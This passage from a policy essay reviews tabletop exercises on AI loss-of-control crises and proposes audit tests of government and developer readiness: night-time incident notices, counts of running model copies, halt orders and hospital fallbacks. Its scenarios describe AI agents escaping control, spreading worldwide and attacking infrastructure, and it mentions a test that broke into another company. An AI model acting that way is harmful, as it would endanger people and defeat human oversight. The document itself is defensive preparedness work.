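Companies have little reason to do this work alone, because everyone benefits from a coordinated response while each company pays for its own preparations. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups collectively invested much less when they did not know where a dangerous threshold lay. He suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. That would discourage empty promises, but it could lead companies to file triggers that almost nothing would set off, which the authority would have to reject.

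### What exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran one in Washington on April 8, 2025. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later reports added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's report, quotes one participant, Peter Huang, who said that no plan or manual existed for such a crisis. He also doubted that anyone could write one for every possible threat, which is a good reason to settle contacts and legal powers before trying to write plans for specific scenarios.

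The institute ran a second exercise in June. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that the two exercises confirmed a gap in understanding, with policymakers knowing much less about the consequences of losing control than AI companies and researchers did. To help close this gap, the paper proposes a warning scale from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control has fundamentally failed. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Read literally, that definition could put the Hugging Face break-in at level 1 because it came from a test, even though it harmed another company.

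RAND ran its *Robot Insurgency* scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

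In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, but if an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They also identified measures worth taking in either case, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

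Participants in all four runs wanted a way to shut down selected machines and thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what else would fail as a result. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

In exercises published in July 2026, senior officials played cabinet members whose government had a stake in an AI developer. The government had funded the developer'sSystem, FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Fifteen to twenty officials took part in each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and suffering political damage. In the second half, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, and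 the government lost the influence it had over FlowGPT's developer.

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that officials in the exercises spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The funding problem also weakens the case for letting the operator's country lead, since that country may want to protect its own company. An affected country should be able to send its own technical team.

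CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two other exercises, held with industry and international partners, which CISA used to prepare a playbook for working together on AI security incidents. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a major incident. One subject was how to educate Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. If such plans stay private, a foreign agency can't learn from them whom the company expects to call.

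By Girven's count, RAND has run its exercises on advanced AI 52 times, using nine scenarios. They are better evidence about what officials don't know than about which response would work, because nobody in a tabletop exercise has to wake a foreign official or stop a real job. *Robot Insurgency* also hid the culprit, so it isn't surprising that participants wanted better ways to identify one.

### A test for outsiders

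*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether each country has an emergency plan that covers AI, has arrangements between agencies, has held exercises since 2024, and conducts reviews after incidents. A government could meet all these criteria even if nobody answers its duty phone. An auditor, a parliamentary committee or a partner country could check for such failures by setting four tasks, with the agreement of the organisations involved.

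The tester could first send a foreign agency a notice, clearly marked as an exercise, at 3 am on a Sunday local time. The response time runs until a person with the power to act repeats back the name of the model, the network address and the action requested. The agency fails if the notice sits in an unread mailbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia, or if the duty officer answers at once but has no way to check that the notice is genuine.

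A single successful test may only mean that the right person was awake. Suppose a notice has to pass through five people in turn, and each answers at night nine times out of ten. The notice gets through about 59% of the time. If each person has an equally reliable deputy, the success rate rises to about 95%.

The next test is a count of known copies and accounts. An auditor secretly starts 20 harmless jobs that use the model, spread among the developer's offices, cloud providers and partner companies. The developer then has an hour to list every running copy and every account with access. If the list includes only 17 of the 20 jobs, it is probably missing around 15% of all running copies. A list that missed 14% of jobs would still include all 20 about one time in twenty, so even a perfect score does not show that the list is complete.

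A list also fails if it arrives the next day, counts a model once when 700 agents are running it, or leaves out a little-used version, as OpenAI's shutdown in July did at first. The test can't include a count of stolen copies, so the developer should give an estimate, its basis and the last known holders.

To test the halt order, the tester phones the duty officer late on a Saturday and asks for one harmless job in a foreign data centre to be stopped. The tester measures the time from the call to the job's last output. The plan fails if the only manager who can approve the order is on a flight, if the data centre insists on a court order that nobody can get before Monday, or if the job restarts on another server. The tester should also disconnect the halt system. Gruetzemacher argues that if a circuit breaker fails, everything it controls should disconnect by default.

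The remaining task is to test whether a hospital that depends on the model can work without it. The safest method is to leave the model running while nurses sort the same referrals by hand, without seeing its answers. Suppose 15 referrals arrive each hour and two nurses can sort 12 between them. After an eight-hour day, 24 patients would still be waiting for a decision, and after five days the backlog would be 120, a full day's referrals. A third nurse sorting six an hour would prevent this. The hospital would also fail the test if its backup model ran through the same account as the original, because the halt order would switch off both.

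All four tasks are worth running together at least once, because the engineer who knows where the copies are may also be the one the hospital calls for help. Testing each task on a different day would hide that overlap.

### Rivals, abuse and the harm from stopping

The most obvious objection is that governments may refuse to share intelligence with rivals. A warning about a stolen model could reveal how the sender found it, or show an opponent where to look for a copy. Officials in the European exercises disagreed about whether to share information widely or only with trusted allies.

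The United States and China said in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Before talks planned for later that month, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it was still an open question what counts as an incident and who would sit at each end of the channel. It also quoted a warning from the researcher Christopher LaRoche that neither government has a clear way to show that an agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

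That danger gives rivals a selfish reason to talk. If an American AI agent gets into a Chinese power company, Washington will want to say so before Beijing concludes that it is under attack. The warning can leave out how officials learned of the intrusion and give only the network addresses, the time and the steps to take. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

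A channel is useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call. Regular tests would show whether the technical staff on each side still answer, though they can't guarantee that leaders will let them answer in a real crisis.

A government could also abuse halt powers by using an emergency request to damage a foreign competitor or cut off a service that journalists use. The 24-hour pause would reduce this risk if it covered only a named agent or stolen copy and required a local official's approval. Like a suspension order, it should end automatically unless renewed, and both governments should publish their reasons. A country that kept sending unfounded requests would lose access to the fast procedure.

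Local approval takes time, and an official who sides with the attacker could refuse it. But in most incidents, a short delay would be less dangerous than a foreign government with the power to switch off any computer. Countries could approve some cases in advance, such as when a file's fingerprint exactly matches that of a stolen model.

Drastic containment could hurt more people than the incident does. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He would reserve them for an imminent loss of human control over the future, and wants governments to build up food supplies, medicines and backup power beforehand. He argues that officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm from it to be manageable.

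Better backups may also make officials more likely to order a shutdown by mistake, so they still need strong evidence and should start with the smallest shutdown that could work. The hospital test would help them choose. If a hospital's fallback works, officials can switch off its model with less risk to patients. If the fallback fails, they need to send staff before the shutdown or leave that hospital's connection open and watch it closely.
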